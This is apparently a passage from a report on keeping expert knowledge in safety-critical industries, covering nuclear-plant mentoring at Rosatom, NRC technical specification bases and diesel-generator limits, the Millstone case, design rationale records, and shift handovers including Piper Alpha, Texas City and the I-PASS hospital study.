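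Operators seem to reserve full maps for a few people. Kozloduy assigned a full map to only one of the five employees who needed urgent action, and partial maps to the group of nine with the next-highest risk.

Recordings take less of the expert's time but leave more work for others. In 2005 Hylko warned that transcribing and editing interviews created a bottleneck, and advised recording selectively. At the time, speech recognition had to be trained on each speaker's voice and on the technical terms. Automatic transcription has probably removed much of this work, but somebody still has to check the text, cut it down and connect it to the right task. Hylko recommends linking an expert's advice to the relevant step of a procedure, so that workers see it when they reach that step. The plant must also correct or delete the advice when the equipment changes, since good advice about an old pump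 may be dangerous for its replacement.

### Mentors, shadowing and overlap

Successors can learn from experts in several ways. In shadowing, the successor watches the expert work. In formal mentoring, the expert also coaches the successor and supervises their attempts at the work. With paid overlap, the plant employs both of them in the same post for a time. If the expert has already retired, the plant can rehire them on a short contract to train someone or document what they know.

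Shadowing an expert suits skills that the expert uses every week, but it is a slow way to learn about rare events. Hylko gives the example of a unit that breaks down on average once every ten years. If breakdowns happen at random, a successor who shadows the expert for six months has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one, and a two-year overlap raises that to only about 18 per cent. For such a fault, simulator practice or an interview about the last breakdown will probably teach the successor more than months of shadowing.

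Rehiring and postponed retirement can also delay the loss of knowledge without preventing it. *Study of Organizational Knowledge Retention Practices in the Utilities* (Barnfather, McFall and Lucietto, 2021) describes a local power plant that had asked several senior operators to stay past retirement age. This keeps their skill available, but nobody else learns it unless the plant uses the extra time for teaching.

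An expert may also be a poor teacher. Atomenergomash, the engineering division of Russia's state nuclear corporation Rosatom, considered this when it paired experts with successors for its "Bridge of Generations" project. It assessed experts' critical knowledge, project experience, health, teaching skill and motivation to pass on what they knew. It assessed successors' technical skill, motivation, project experience, innovativeness and loyalty. These criteria are sensible, but the experts rated their own teaching, and a poor teacher may not realize they are one. Loyalty is a reasonable concern because the plant loses its investment if the successor resigns. But a manager who confuses loyalty with deference could pass over the person most likely to ask why things are done a certain way.

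Under Rosatom's general mentoring system, the mentor and successor agree on learning goals. The mentor then writes a plan, guides the training and evaluates the successor's performance. The head of department evaluates the mentor. A board of managers, human resources staff and experts approves the list of mentors and reviews the results. The board's review matters because mentors evaluate their own successors. For critical tasks, a plant could also require the successor to do the work unaided while a qualified person other than the mentor watches.

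The IAEA sets no standard length for mentoring or overlap, and a single figure would make little sense. A plant that waits until an expert has the top attrition score before pairing them with a beginner may start too late, because the knowledge needed in the most critical posts takes longer to acquire than the expert is expected to stay.

### What Rosatom's figures show

Rosatom has more than 350 enterprises and institutes. According to the IAEA, it tested a procedure for preserving knowledge in five of its research organisations in 2012 and 2013. The trial identified more than 300 people with critical and unique knowledge and produced nine multimedia training modules.

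Working groups, which typically included knowledge managers, an IT specialist and a psychologist, first gained the experts' cooperation and identified which of their knowledge was undocumented. They then filmed interviews, drew concept maps with the experts and assembled the results. The organisations also described each research topic, including its history, the possible solutions, the one chosen and the criteria for choosing it. Such a record could preserve some of the reasoning a successor needs, including why researchers rejected an alternative.

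The pilot had nine modules for 300 knowledge holders. The organisations may still have drawn on most of these experts, because one module can cover a topic that many people know, and the pilot also included seminars and master classes. Judging whether the modules captured what the 300 knew would require knowing how many of them contributed and how much of their critical knowledge the modules covered. Experts reviewed the modules and the customer approved them, which should have caught factual errors, but neither the experts nor the customer could easily tell whether a newcomer would understand the material.

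The mentoring system began as a pilot in 17 Rosatom companies in 2013, with full implementation the next year. It has five categories.

| Who has a mentor | Required? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Students on practical training | Optional | Recruit the best students |
| Newly hired young staff | Yes | Help them adapt, and keep them through the first year |
| Young professionals learning core expertise | Optional, where the organisation has identified a risk of losing it | Pass on expertise |
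| Managers new to their level | Yes | Help them adapt and avoid poor decisions |
| High-potential staff | Yes | Develop future leaders |

Only the third category is mainly meant to keep critical knowledge, and it is optional. The total number of mentoring pairs at Rosatom would therefore be a poor measure of how many experts were training a successor.

"Bridge of Generations" was closer to that purpose. It identified nearly 160 people at six companies as holders of unique and critical knowledge and another 87 as holders of knowledge, and selected more than 100 successors. There were apparently too few successors for each expert to have their own, although one successor may learn from several experts.

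The average age of line managers also fell between 2009 and 2012, from 55 to 47.5 at one pilot company and from 47 to 45.5 at the other. This could count as progress for Atomenergomash, which wanted a younger workforce, but it isn't evidence that knowledge was passed on. Average age falls whenever younger people replace experienced staff who leave, even if nobody trains them.

The results at Palo Verde, a US plant, relate more directly to safe operation. The plant used mentoring and job rotation alongside its audits. Its performance improved between 2008 and 2013, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US industry's own evaluator, rated it "excellent". But Palo Verde was trying to improve many things at once, so we can't tell from the rating how much mentoring contributed. A better test would compare how well successors who had mentors and similar successors who did not diagnose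 the same faults on a simulator. The IAEA's case studies contain no such comparison, so they are better evidence that operators can organise mentoring than that it works.

### Why some experts hold back

The only person who can repair a machine has some job security, and teaching a successor may weaken it. Hylko says about 10 per cent of workers refuse to share their expertise, but gives no source. Some fear losing their job or status. Others want to sell their knowledge as consultants, resent the company over a missed promotion, have no time, or expect their answers to be filed and never used. The share who refuse may be higher among people with unique knowledge, since they have the most to lose.

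Barnfather and colleagues surveyed workers at the local power plant and received 23 complete responses from a group of 43. Six respondents agreed that people at the plant were willing to share knowledge, six disagreed and eleven were neutral. On a scale where lower scores are better and 3 is neutral, the average was 3.04, which the researchers counted as a failure. With so few responses, lowering one person's score by two points would have turned the failure into a pass. The survey suggests that the staff were divided rather than generally unwilling. But in earlier work at the plant, some operators had been unable or had refused to give interviewers detailed information.

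Managers can make such fears worse. In "Bridge of Generations", a council of experts worked with technical managers and human resources staff to select the knowledge holders and their successors, and identified "employees for release". The IAEA does not explain the phrase, but it seems to mean people whom the company expected to leave. If so, experts had good reason to wonder whether training a successor would put them among those employees. Atomenergomash also offered participants a special pension programme, career opportunities and payment linked to results, which may have reassured some of them.

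ČEZ, the Czech operator, rewards experts with training, trips to conferences, certificates, dinners with managers and sometimes money. Kozloduy considered extra incentives unnecessary because it believed its staff already shared knowledge willingly. Neither reports how many experts refused. Rewards also don't address some of the reasons on Hylko's list. An expert who expects nobody to use the record needs to see a colleague use it, and one who fears dismissal needs a credible assurance about their job.

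### Knowledge that stays with one successor

Even when mentoring succeeds, the plant can remain almost as exposed as before, because the successor is now the only person who knows the job. The IAEA warns that passing knowledge directly from one person to another leaves no lasting, accessible record, and advises managers to consider adding a second method that creates one.

Training a second successor greatly reduces the risk of losing an expert's knowledge, but a considerable risk remains. If each successor has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that a single successor leaves within five years is about 41 per cent. With two successors who decide independently, the chance of losing both in that time is about 17 per cent, and it is higher if both might leave for the same reason. TVA asked its steamfitter "Byron" to coach several colleagues and also filmed him tapping pipes,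 which reduced its dependence on any one of them. The film may help a trained colleague who has forgotten the sound, but a beginner who taps in the wrong place needs someone to correct them.

A written or filmed record is useful only if people can find it. ČEZ warns that users become frustrated if they need more than three clicks to reach it. Barnfather and colleagues describe databases that fill up until staff can no longer tell useful lessons from outdated instructions.

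Language models might make such archives easier to search. A new engineer could ask about a tank in ordinary language and get an answer drawn from thousands of old reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has this aim, according to FedScoop's 2026 article *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she hoped to hear in a year that a newer employee "could easily tap into decades of institutional knowledge". The NRC already uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI, and wants staff to learn to check and challenge the output of such tools.

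These were hopes for the coming year, and FedScoop gives no trial results or error rates. An error rate averaged over all questions could also hide the most dangerous mistakes. If the records contain no reason for the four-metre limit, the correct answer is that nobody recorded one. A language model might generate a plausible reason, such as keeping the water cool, and a planner who believed it could lower the limit with more confidence than if he had found nothing. A useful trial would include questions whose answers are not in the archive and count how often the model gives an invented reason.

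Better search also cannot find knowledge that is not in the archive. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, similarly said that AI would not work without the data. Plants that use these tools will still need to interview their experts.

### Knowledge that nobody had

Interviews and mentoring both assume that the expert has the knowledge. Sometimes the organisation has never had it, as with the simulator unit that had nobody to cover instrumentation and control. Such a gap is easier to notice than an expert's confident but wrong explanation of something that works.

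This can easily happen where people never learn the results of their decisions. Hylko notes that when a task is divided among many employees, one of them may make an assessment, pass it on and never hear whether it was right. Such an employee can work for twenty years without correcting a mistaken belief. Even skilled interviewing or good mentoring would then pass that belief on to others.

When work goes well, experts can also fail to notice that they don't know why. Suppose a crew has fitted the same pump seals for decades, and the seals hardly ever leak because the supplier's rubber contains an additive that neither the crew nor the supplier thinks is important. The foreman credits the careful way he tightens the bolts, and he trains his successor to do the same. Then the supplier changes the recipe and the seals begin to leak, although the successor tightens the bolts exactly as he was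 taught.

No interview could have uncovered the role of the additive, but ordinary records might help engineers work it out afterwards. If the plant kept batch numbers, the supplier's specifications and a few old seals, engineers could compare the old rubber with the new. Retention plans rightly concentrate on what experts know to be critical, but this is a reason to also keep some process details and samples that no expert considers important. Storing everything would be impractical, but some items, such as old seals, cost very little to keep.

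## Writing down why a safety rule exists

To learn the reason for a limit set thirty years ago, an interviewer has to find the engineer who set it, prompt the right memory and check that it is accurate. US nuclear law avoids some of this work by requiring a written reason for most operating limits before a plant gets its licence. Software engineers have developed simpler ways to record their reasons.

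### The design basis

US regulation 10 CFR 50.2 defines a plant's design basis as two kinds of information about each structure, system or component. The eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists them as:

- the specific functions that the item must perform
- the values, or ranges of values, that designers chose for its controlling parameters as "reference bounds for design".

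Some of these values come from generally accepted engineering practice. Others come from analysing a postulated accident, using calculations, experiments or both.

In the invented example of the water tank, the function is to supply the emergency pumps with water that contains no air, and the value is four metres. The calculation in the drawer shows how the value follows from the function. On a strict reading, the definition of design bases covers the function and the value but not the calculation, so a plant's staff could have a complete set of design bases and still be unable to explain a value. Many engineers use the term more loosely, to include the explanation.

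The NRC had trouble with the definition too. Its staff admitted in a draft guide, *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*, that they had applied it inconsistently. In an industry paper of the same title, Pietrangelo expected a common understanding to improve the clarity and efficiency of inspections, reviews of proposed changes, and decisions about which problems an operator must report.

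### Operating limits and their bases

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are the rules for operating it safely. 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications*, requires them to follow from the accident analyses in the plant's safety analysis report. Under the regulation, they include limits on variables such as pressure and temperature, the equipment that must be working, and the tests that staff must carry out.

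The applicant must also submit "a summary statement of the bases or reasons" for the specifications. Operators and regulators call the resulting text the bases. The rules on required equipment and conditions need a further justification, because the regulation gives four criteria for including them. A reactor must have such a rule for:

1. control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor's cooling circuit
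2. any condition that an accident analysis assumes at the start, such as a water level
3. equipment that the plant relies on to limit the effects of an accident
4. equipment that experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety.

The bases give the criterion that each of these rules meets, so a successor knows roughly what kind of reason to look for. For example, a rule under the second criterion should trace back to an assumption in a particular analysis.

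The regulation also states that the bases do not become part of the specifications, so they are not binding in the same way. A guide by the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), the NRC's predecessor, described the same arrangement, under which an operator needs prior approval to change a specification. An operator can usually revise the bases without that approval if the change passes a screening test, and tell the NRC afterwards. For example, Florida Power & Light summarised its changes to the bases at its Turkey Point plant in a report covering May 2008 to December 2009.

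An operator can easily correct a mistaken reason for a safety limit without amending the licence, but this also leaves the reason less protected than the limit. Over several revisions, an operator could shorten a careful explanation to a sentence without changing any rule.

The one large exception to the US requirement for reasons is administrative controls, which are the rules on organisation, management, procedures, record-keeping, review and audit. But a rule about who must review a test result may depend on past experience as much as a pump limit does. Many provisions in a frontier safety framework are administrative in this sense, so an AI developer that copied the US requirement exactly would leave them unexplained.

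The NRC publishes model specifications for each main reactor design, which operators adapt to their own plants. According to the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, each set has one volume of rules and another of bases. The NRC's *Westinghouse STS* (2021), the volume of rules for Westinghouse reactors, includes a real rule similar to the one for the invented tank. Operators must check every 12 hours that a tank supplying water to the steam generators holds at least 110,000 gallons, a figure that each plant replaces with its own. The rule gives no reason for the figure, so anyone who has only that volume is in the same position as the maintenance planner.

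### Running without a diesel generator

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the pumps that remove the heat need electricity, which normally comes from the grid. The standard arrangement divides the safety equipment into two sets, called trains, either of which is enough on its own. Each train has its own diesel generator in case the grid fails.

The table shows what operators of a Westinghouse reactor must do when one of the two diesel generators is out of service. The reasons come from the bases for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, another US design with very similar rules.

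| Time allowed | Required action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Check that the grid connections are available | The plant now depends more heavily on them |
| 4 hours, if matching equipment in the other train has also failed | Treat the equipment that the broken diesel supports as out of service too | If the grid failed, neither train could do that job |
| 24 hours | Establish that the other diesel does not have the same fault, or test that it starts | One cause could disable both |
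| 72 hours | Repair the diesel | See below |
| A further 6 hours | Shut the reactor down if any of these deadlines has passed | Operators can do this from full power without straining the plant |

The time allowed falls sharply if the plant loses more of its protection. Operators have 12 hours if a diesel generator and a grid connection are both out, and 2 hours if both diesel generators are out.

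The 72-hour limit guards against an accident that happens while the plant has no power from the grid. In the NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox STS* (2021), the bases explain that at least one train must still have power after the plant loses all grid power and suffers the worst single equipment failure. A plant with one diesel out of service no longer meets that standard. If the grid fails and the other diesel does not start, the electric emergency pumps stop. Some plants also have a steam-driven pump, which would still work.

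Why, then, may the plant run at all? The NRC's *BWOG STS* (2001), an earlier edition of the same bases, takes the figure of 72 hours from Regulatory Guide 1.93 and gives three considerations:

- The remaining diesel and the grid can supply enough power.
- Staff need a reasonable time for repairs.
- An accident is unlikely in so short a period.

Some invented figures illustrate the third consideration. Suppose a plant loses the grid once every 25 years on average, and the remaining diesel fails one time in 20 when needed. The chance of both happening during a 72-hour repair is about 1 in 60,000. If the grid deteriorates and fails once every five years, the chance rises to about 1 in 12,000, even though the operators follow the same rule.

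A reader who has only the rule would miss this dependence on the grid and the assumption about repairs. If the manufacturer stops making spare parts and a typical repair now takes two weeks, 72 hours is no longer a reasonable time. The plant might ask for a longer limit, when buying spare parts in advance would be safer. The 24-hour check could also become a formality. Someone who knows that it is meant to find shared faults will ask whether both diesels received the same bad batch of fuel, or whether the same technician made the same mistake on each.

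Plants with an approved risk programme can now calculate their own repair time, up to 30 days, instead of using the fixed 72-hour limit. With the original invented figures, a 30-day repair would raise the chance of losing both supplies to about 1 in 6,000. An operator using this option must recalculate the repair time when other equipment fails or goes out for maintenance, unless the change would allow a longer time. Recalculating makes staff revisit some of the reasoning behind the limit, which they can forget if they only apply the fixed 72 hours.

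### What the written reasons leave out

The bases for the diesel limit are useful but fairly thin. In the 2001 edition, the NRC gives the same three considerations, in almost the same words, for limits of 4, 24 and 72 hours. A reader can see what the NRC considered but not why it chose 72 hours over 48 or 96. The bases cite Regulatory Guide 1.93 as the source of the number, which may itself be somebody's judgement. If so, telling a successor would keep them from searching for a calculation that never existed.

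Other limits come directly from an analysis, and their bases are much more informative. One concerns the pool where plants keep used fuel. If a fuel assembly falls and breaks, the water above it traps some of the radioactive iodine it releases. The standard analysis of this accident assumes 23 feet of water above the damaged fuel, so the plant must keep at least that depth whenever staff move fuel in the pool.

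The bases also note that an assembly that came to rest on top of the storage rack would have slightly less than 23 feet of water above it. To compensate, the analysis assumes that every fuel rod in the assembly breaks, although calculations show that only the first few rows would. Without the bases, an engineer who later wanted to make the analysis more realistic could easily count only the rods that would break, and so remove the margin that compensates for the missing water.

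A written reason can also be checked. The limit on water in a Babcock & Wilcox steam generator is set to keep the mass below 57,000 pounds, because more water would make a broken steam pipe more dangerous. The NRC describes this as 10 per cent less than the 62,600 pounds in the accident analysis, but it is about 9 per cent less. The difference hardly matters, but a reader can find it only because the bases give both figures.

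The bases explain current rules much better than deleted ones. In 2001, the specifications also set a total limit of six days for repairs to any combination of diesels and grid connections, because failures could overlap. A grid connection might fail just before staff repaired a diesel, starting a new 72-hour period, and the diesel might fail again before they repaired the connection. If each repair had only its own 72-hour deadline, a plant could spend nine days without its full set of power supplies and still meet every deadline.

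The 2021 rule for Westinghouse reactors has no six-day limit, and the 2021 bases for a failed grid connection at Babcock & Wilcox reactors no longer discuss the limit. The NRC may well have had a good reason to remove it. But an engineer who notices the same gap today would have to search old editions and change proposals to learn that the NRC once closed the gap and later removed the limit that closed it. A short note on each deleted rule would make that search unnecessary.

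The NRC has encouraged fuller bases, and its *Final Policy Statement on Technical Specifications Improvements* lists improved bases among several changes that the agency expected to make plants safer. The agency was predicting the combined effect of these changes, so the statement is not evidence that better explanations prevent accidents.

### Reconstructing lost reasons

Inspectors discovered in the mid-1980s that some operators had not kept adequate records of their design bases. Many operators then began reconstitution programmes, in which engineers searched archives, asked the original designers for documents, and redid calculations they could not find.

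Repeating a calculation is only a partial substitute for finding the original, because it can show that a value is acceptable now but may not show why the designer chose it. Engineers who redid the whirlpool calculation for the invented tank might conclude that 3.6 metres was enough. They would not learn whether the designer had rounded up for convenience or had added 40 centimetres because the level gauge was unreliable.

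In a 1992 policy statement, the NRC said that keeping design documents current and accessible helps to ensure that the physical plant matches its design bases, that equipment can do its job, and that staff operate the plant as its designers intended. The NRC told all operators of power reactors to assess their own documents and decide whether they needed a programme to reconstruct missing records, but it did not order anyone to do so. It also supported industry guidance on how to organise the information.

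The regulator then cut back the team inspections that focused on design. A 1991 survey had found such inspections burdensome, and operators were adopting the industry guidance voluntarily. The cutback was understandable, but it left operators to judge their own records with less outside checking. Noticing that nobody ever filed a particular calculation is much harder than counting the documents on file.

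### Millstone

Events at the Millstone plant in Connecticut showed the weakness of this approach. During refuelling at its oldest reactor, workers routinely moved the whole core into the spent fuel pool, although the safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. More hot fuel in the pool means more heat to remove. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, raised the problem with his managers in 1992, and it became national news in early 1996.

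All three of Millstone's reactors were shut down by the end of March 1996. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never ran again. The NRC fined the operator, Northeast Utilities, $2.1 million in 1997. Losing the output of three reactors for more than two years must have cost the company far more.

Unlike the calculation in the drawer, the written assumption about the core was available to the people planning the refuelling, but they either did not consult it or did not act on it. A better archive would not have solved this, because somebody still had to compare the practice with the assumption whenever the plant planned a refuelling.

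In October 1996 the NRC wrote to every operator of a US power reactor, giving them 120 days to explain, under oath, why they were confident that their equipment and procedures matched their design bases. Operators also had to describe how they controlled design changes and corrected discrepancies, and whether they had carried out a reconstitution programme.

The demand was much stricter than the 1992 policy because a false answer could have legal consequences. But a description of good procedures is weaker evidence than a test of them. An inspector would learn more about the state of the records by picking twenty limits at random and asking the operator to produce the reason for each.

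### The design authority

A plant also needs somebody whose job is to understand these reasons. INSAG-19, a 2003 report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, addresses this need. The group was concerned that design knowledge is spread among the original designer, equipment manufacturers, contractors and the operator, and that some of these companies may merge or close during the plant's life.

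INSAG-19 recommended that each operator have a formal design authority, a part of the organisation that maintains knowledge of the design and must approve any change to it. The design authority can assign detailed knowledge of some systems to outside firms, called responsible designers. For example, the reactor's supplier might keep the detailed calculations for the core. The operator keeps overall responsibility.

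For the water tank, the design authority would have to approve the larger pumps before anyone ordered them. Its engineers would ask what the tank level depends on, and if they could not find out, they would have to repeat the calculation. At least one group would therefore read the written reason regularly. The arrangement can still fail if the authority has too few staff or if managers treat its approval as a formality at the end of a project. Its members also retire and resign, so it needs the same audits and retention plans as the rest of the plant.

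### Methods from engineering and software

Bases documents explain a finished rule, but designers in other fields have also tried to record the discussion that led to a decision. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, in which people record a question, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each answer.

For the tank, the question would be how to keep air out of the pumps. The answers might include a minimum level of four metres, a lower level with an alarm, or a plate over the outlet to prevent a whirlpool. If the record showed that the designers rejected the plate because it could block the flow, a successor would not propose it again without dealing with that problem.

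Recording this level of detail takes a lot of effort, because people have to stop during a discussion and decide whether a remark is an answer, an argument or a new question. The designers do the extra work, but most of the benefit goes to successors they may never meet.

Architecture decision records are less demanding. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, described them in 2011 as short text files that developers store alongside the program's code. Each file records one decision, along with its title, status, circumstances and expected consequences. When developers reverse a decision, they keep the old record, mark it as superseded and write a new one.

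| | Bases document | Issue-based system | Architecture decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One operating rule | A question and the debate about it | One decision |
| Rejected options | Rarely included | Always included | Often included, but optional |
| When the decision changes | The operator rewrites the text | People add new answers and arguments | The old record stays, marked as superseded |
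| Effort | Moderate | High | Low |

Keeping superseded records would have helped with the six-day limit, because the old reason would still be next to the new one. Bases documents, though, have the advantage that every rule of the relevant kind must have an entry, whereas software developers write a decision record only when they think a decision is important enough.

The evidence on whether people keep up these records is discouraging. In a 2023 study of public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, Georg Buchgeher and colleagues found that use of decision records was growing but still low, and that about half of the projects that had any had only one to five. Many teams had apparently tried the method and stopped. Some of these projects may have been small, with few decisions to record, and companies with paid staff might do better.

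There is less evidence on whether people find the records useful. In a 1996 study, Laurent Karsenty gave designers a record of the reasoning behind an existing design and noted the questions they asked while trying to understand the design. They often asked about the reasons for decisions, but the record answered fewer than half of their questions. This suggests that people want such records, but that those who write them are poor at predicting what a successor will ask. A simple remedy is to have a colleague who was not involved read the draft and ask questions before the writer leaves.

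### How rationale records fail

A reason written afterwards can look exactly like an original one. In a 1986 paper, David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that software designers should present their work as if they had followed an orderly process, because a tidy account is easier to use than a history of false starts. They also wanted the account to include rejected alternatives. This is good advice for explaining a design but risky for safety limits. If a designer guessed a limit of four metres and a later engineer supplies a convincing calculation, readers will trust the figure more than they should. Each record should therefore include its author, its date and whether the reason is original or reconstructed.

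Records also become outdated when equipment changes, as with the tank and its larger pumps. A reviewer who rereads the explanation every few years may not notice, since the text hasn't changed. A more reliable method is to write the assumption as a condition, such as "recalculate if the pumps draw more than 200 litres a second", and attach it to the pumps' records, where the engineer who replaces the pumps will see it.

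Other records are correct but nobody can find them. The NRC makes the explanations of its operating limits easy to find by numbering them to match the rules. The explanation for rule 3.8.1, on power supplies, is at B 3.8.1 in the bases. The source behind an explanation is harder to find. The bases often refer to a chapter of the safety analysis report or to a separate guide, which may refer to something else, and each extra step makes it more likely that a document will be missing.

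If a power reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must review the event and record its cause and the basis for the corrective action. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the operator may discard the records of that review three years after it reports the event to the NRC. The report remains, but the review records may be the only place where engineers explained why they rejected a different repair. An operator that expects to run a plant for another forty years has good reason to keep them longer.

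## Handing over a shift or a post

A written explanation helps a successor only if they know it exists and what has changed since it was written. People usually pass this on at a handover, when one person transfers responsibility to another along with the information needed to do the job. Researchers have studied shift handovers, which happen two or three times a day in control rooms. There is much less evidence on how to hand over a post well, which a chief engineer may do only once in ten years.

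### The shift handover

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, and its *Guide to Good Practices for Operations Turnover* (1993) covers shift changes there. A control-room handover typically has five steps, which catch different mistakes:

1. The outgoing operator prepares. DOE advises operators to start noting what the next shift will need as soon as their own shift begins. After twelve hours, a tired operator may forget what happened in the first.
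2. The incoming operator reads the logs, the readings from tours of the plant, and the status boards. This can reveal events that the outgoing operator forgot or thought too routine to mention.
3. The incoming operator walks along the control panels and compares them with the log. If the log gives the level in the emergency water tank as 4.2 metres but the gauge now reads 3.9, one of them is wrong or the tank is leaking.
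4. The two operators talk face to face, and the incoming operator asks questions. They can clear up misunderstandings and discuss suspicions that nobody has written down.
5. The incoming operator explicitly accepts responsibility. Without a clear moment of transfer, each operator might expect the other to answer an alarm.

DOE also describes a checklist for each post that covers equipment in service, tests in progress, the status of safety requirements and the documents to read.

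Some handovers need more time than others. In *Shift handover*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, advises organisations to identify the riskier ones. Nuclear operators have reported that handovers get harder the longer the incoming person has been away. HSE also recommends finishing risky tasks within a single shift, although ABS, which certifies ships and offshore structures, says this is often impossible.

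### Piper Alpha and Texas City

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, contractors removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework to service it, and covered the opening with a metal plate. They had not refitted the valve by the evening. The night shift knew that the pump was out of service for maintenance, but not that the valve was missing. When a second pump stopped, they tried to start the first. Flammable liquid escaped around the plate and exploded, and 167 people died in the disaster.

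A control panel would not normally show that a valve is missing, so the night shift depended on someone telling them or on finding the right paperwork. HSE notes that Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the failure to pass on information at the shift change was one of many factors. The platform's permit system had not linked the valve job to the other maintenance on the pump. Staff had set the fire pumps not to start automatically, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire. A better handover might have prevented the first explosion, but it could not have fixed these weaknesses.

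During a restart at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the night shift partly filled a distillation tower. Their one-line log entry recorded that they had brought liquid into the unit, but not which equipment they had filled or how they had left the valves. The day shift continued the restart, pumping in more liquid for about three hours while hardly any flowed out. The tower flooded, and the explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

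The tower's level gauge also gave false readings, and a high-level alarm failed. The CSB blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP, according to the trade publication Reliable Plant.

The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* names poor communication, especially at shift handover, as a key contributor to both accidents and to those at Grangemouth and Buncefield. Such lists show that poor handovers can contribute to disasters, but not how often they do, because nobody counts the poor handovers that did no harm. The lists are more useful for showing where to take care. HSE says that most accidents caused by shift handover failures involved planned maintenance, when equipment may be in a state the next shift has no reason to expect.

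### How four control centres hand over

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Patterson, Roth and colleagues compared handovers in NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre. They listed 21 strategies that might improve a handover, looked for them in notes from about 420 hours of earlier observation, and found 19 at one or more sites. The table shows some of the differences between the sites.

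| Strategy | Mission control | Nuclear plants | Railway | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming person checks displays | Routine | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| Outgoing person writes a summary first | Routine | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Outgoing team explains its views on changes to plans | Routine | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |
| Outgoing person stays to watch | For an hour | Rare | Rare | Rare |
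| Incoming person repeats the information back | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed | Not observed |

Mission control comes closest to handing over the reasons for a decision, because outgoing controllers explain their views on plans. In one case, a power unit on the shuttle had a hydraulic leak, and the outgoing controller thought the crew should switch the unit off during re-entry to avoid relying on a faulty system. He passed on this view, so his successor could defend it if others reconsidered the plan overnight.

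A successor can also notice when a predecessor is wrong, since a person who has worked on a problem all day may have stopped questioning what they know. In 16 mission control handovers, incoming staff asked 75 questions, 8 of them to detect errors, such as whether the outgoing person knew something for sure.

The lack of read-back is surprising, because safety specialists often describe it as standard practice in nuclear power and aviation. Perhaps operators read back individual instructions but not a summary of a whole shift. The comparison by Patterson and colleagues is a good source of ideas, but they did not measure whether any strategy prevented errors, so mission control's longer list does not prove that its handovers were safer. They had also collected most of their data for other purposes, so they may have missed some strategies.

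### The I-PASS study

Hospitals provide better evidence about results, since doctors hand over many patients every day and errors are common enough to count. Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a handover programme called I-PASS and published the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). The name is a reminder of what a doctor should cover for each patient:

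- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back and asks questions.

The mnemonic was only one part of the programme. Residents (doctors training in a specialty) attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and could study a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe handovers and give feedback. Hospitals built the I-PASS headings into their written handover forms and ran a publicity campaign to keep staff using them.

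Nine paediatric residency programmes in the US and Canada tested I-PASS between January 2011 and May 2013. Each measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then measured errors again in the same months of the following year. Nurses searched medical records and incident reports and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

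| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions reviewed | 5,516 | 5,224 | |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Non-preventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 | Not significant |

The handovers took no longer, but the programme required three hours of workshop and role-play for each of the 875 residents who agreed to provide data. That is more than 2,600 hours, not counting the senior doctors' time.

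The steady rate of non-preventable harm supports I-PASS, because a general fall in reporting would probably have lowered the recorded rates of both kinds of harm. Doctors also included every key item in their handovers more often than before. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old methods, so other safety improvements could have caused some of the fall in preventable harm. The nurses who collected the data knew whether I-PASS was in use, and the two doctors initially agreed on only about 70 per cent of classifications.

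Results also varied widely between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. At one hospital they fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, and across the other eight the fall was about 17 per cent. Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors at the start, did not change significantly. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which seems too large a fall for better handovers alone to explain.

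Because the hospitals introduced everything together, the study can't show whether the mnemonic would have worked without the training and observation. An organisation that copies only the form can't assume it will get the same results.

### Later evidence on I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals and several specialties, with outside mentors coaching each hospital for 18 months (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of observed spoken handovers that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20 to 66 per cent. Residents reported 47 per cent fewer cases of harm from poor handovers. Their reports are weaker evidence than the 2014 error counts, because residents who have just trained in a new method may be less inclined to blame handovers for harm. Several of the researchers also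 held shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although the company had no part in the study and independent statisticians analysed the data.

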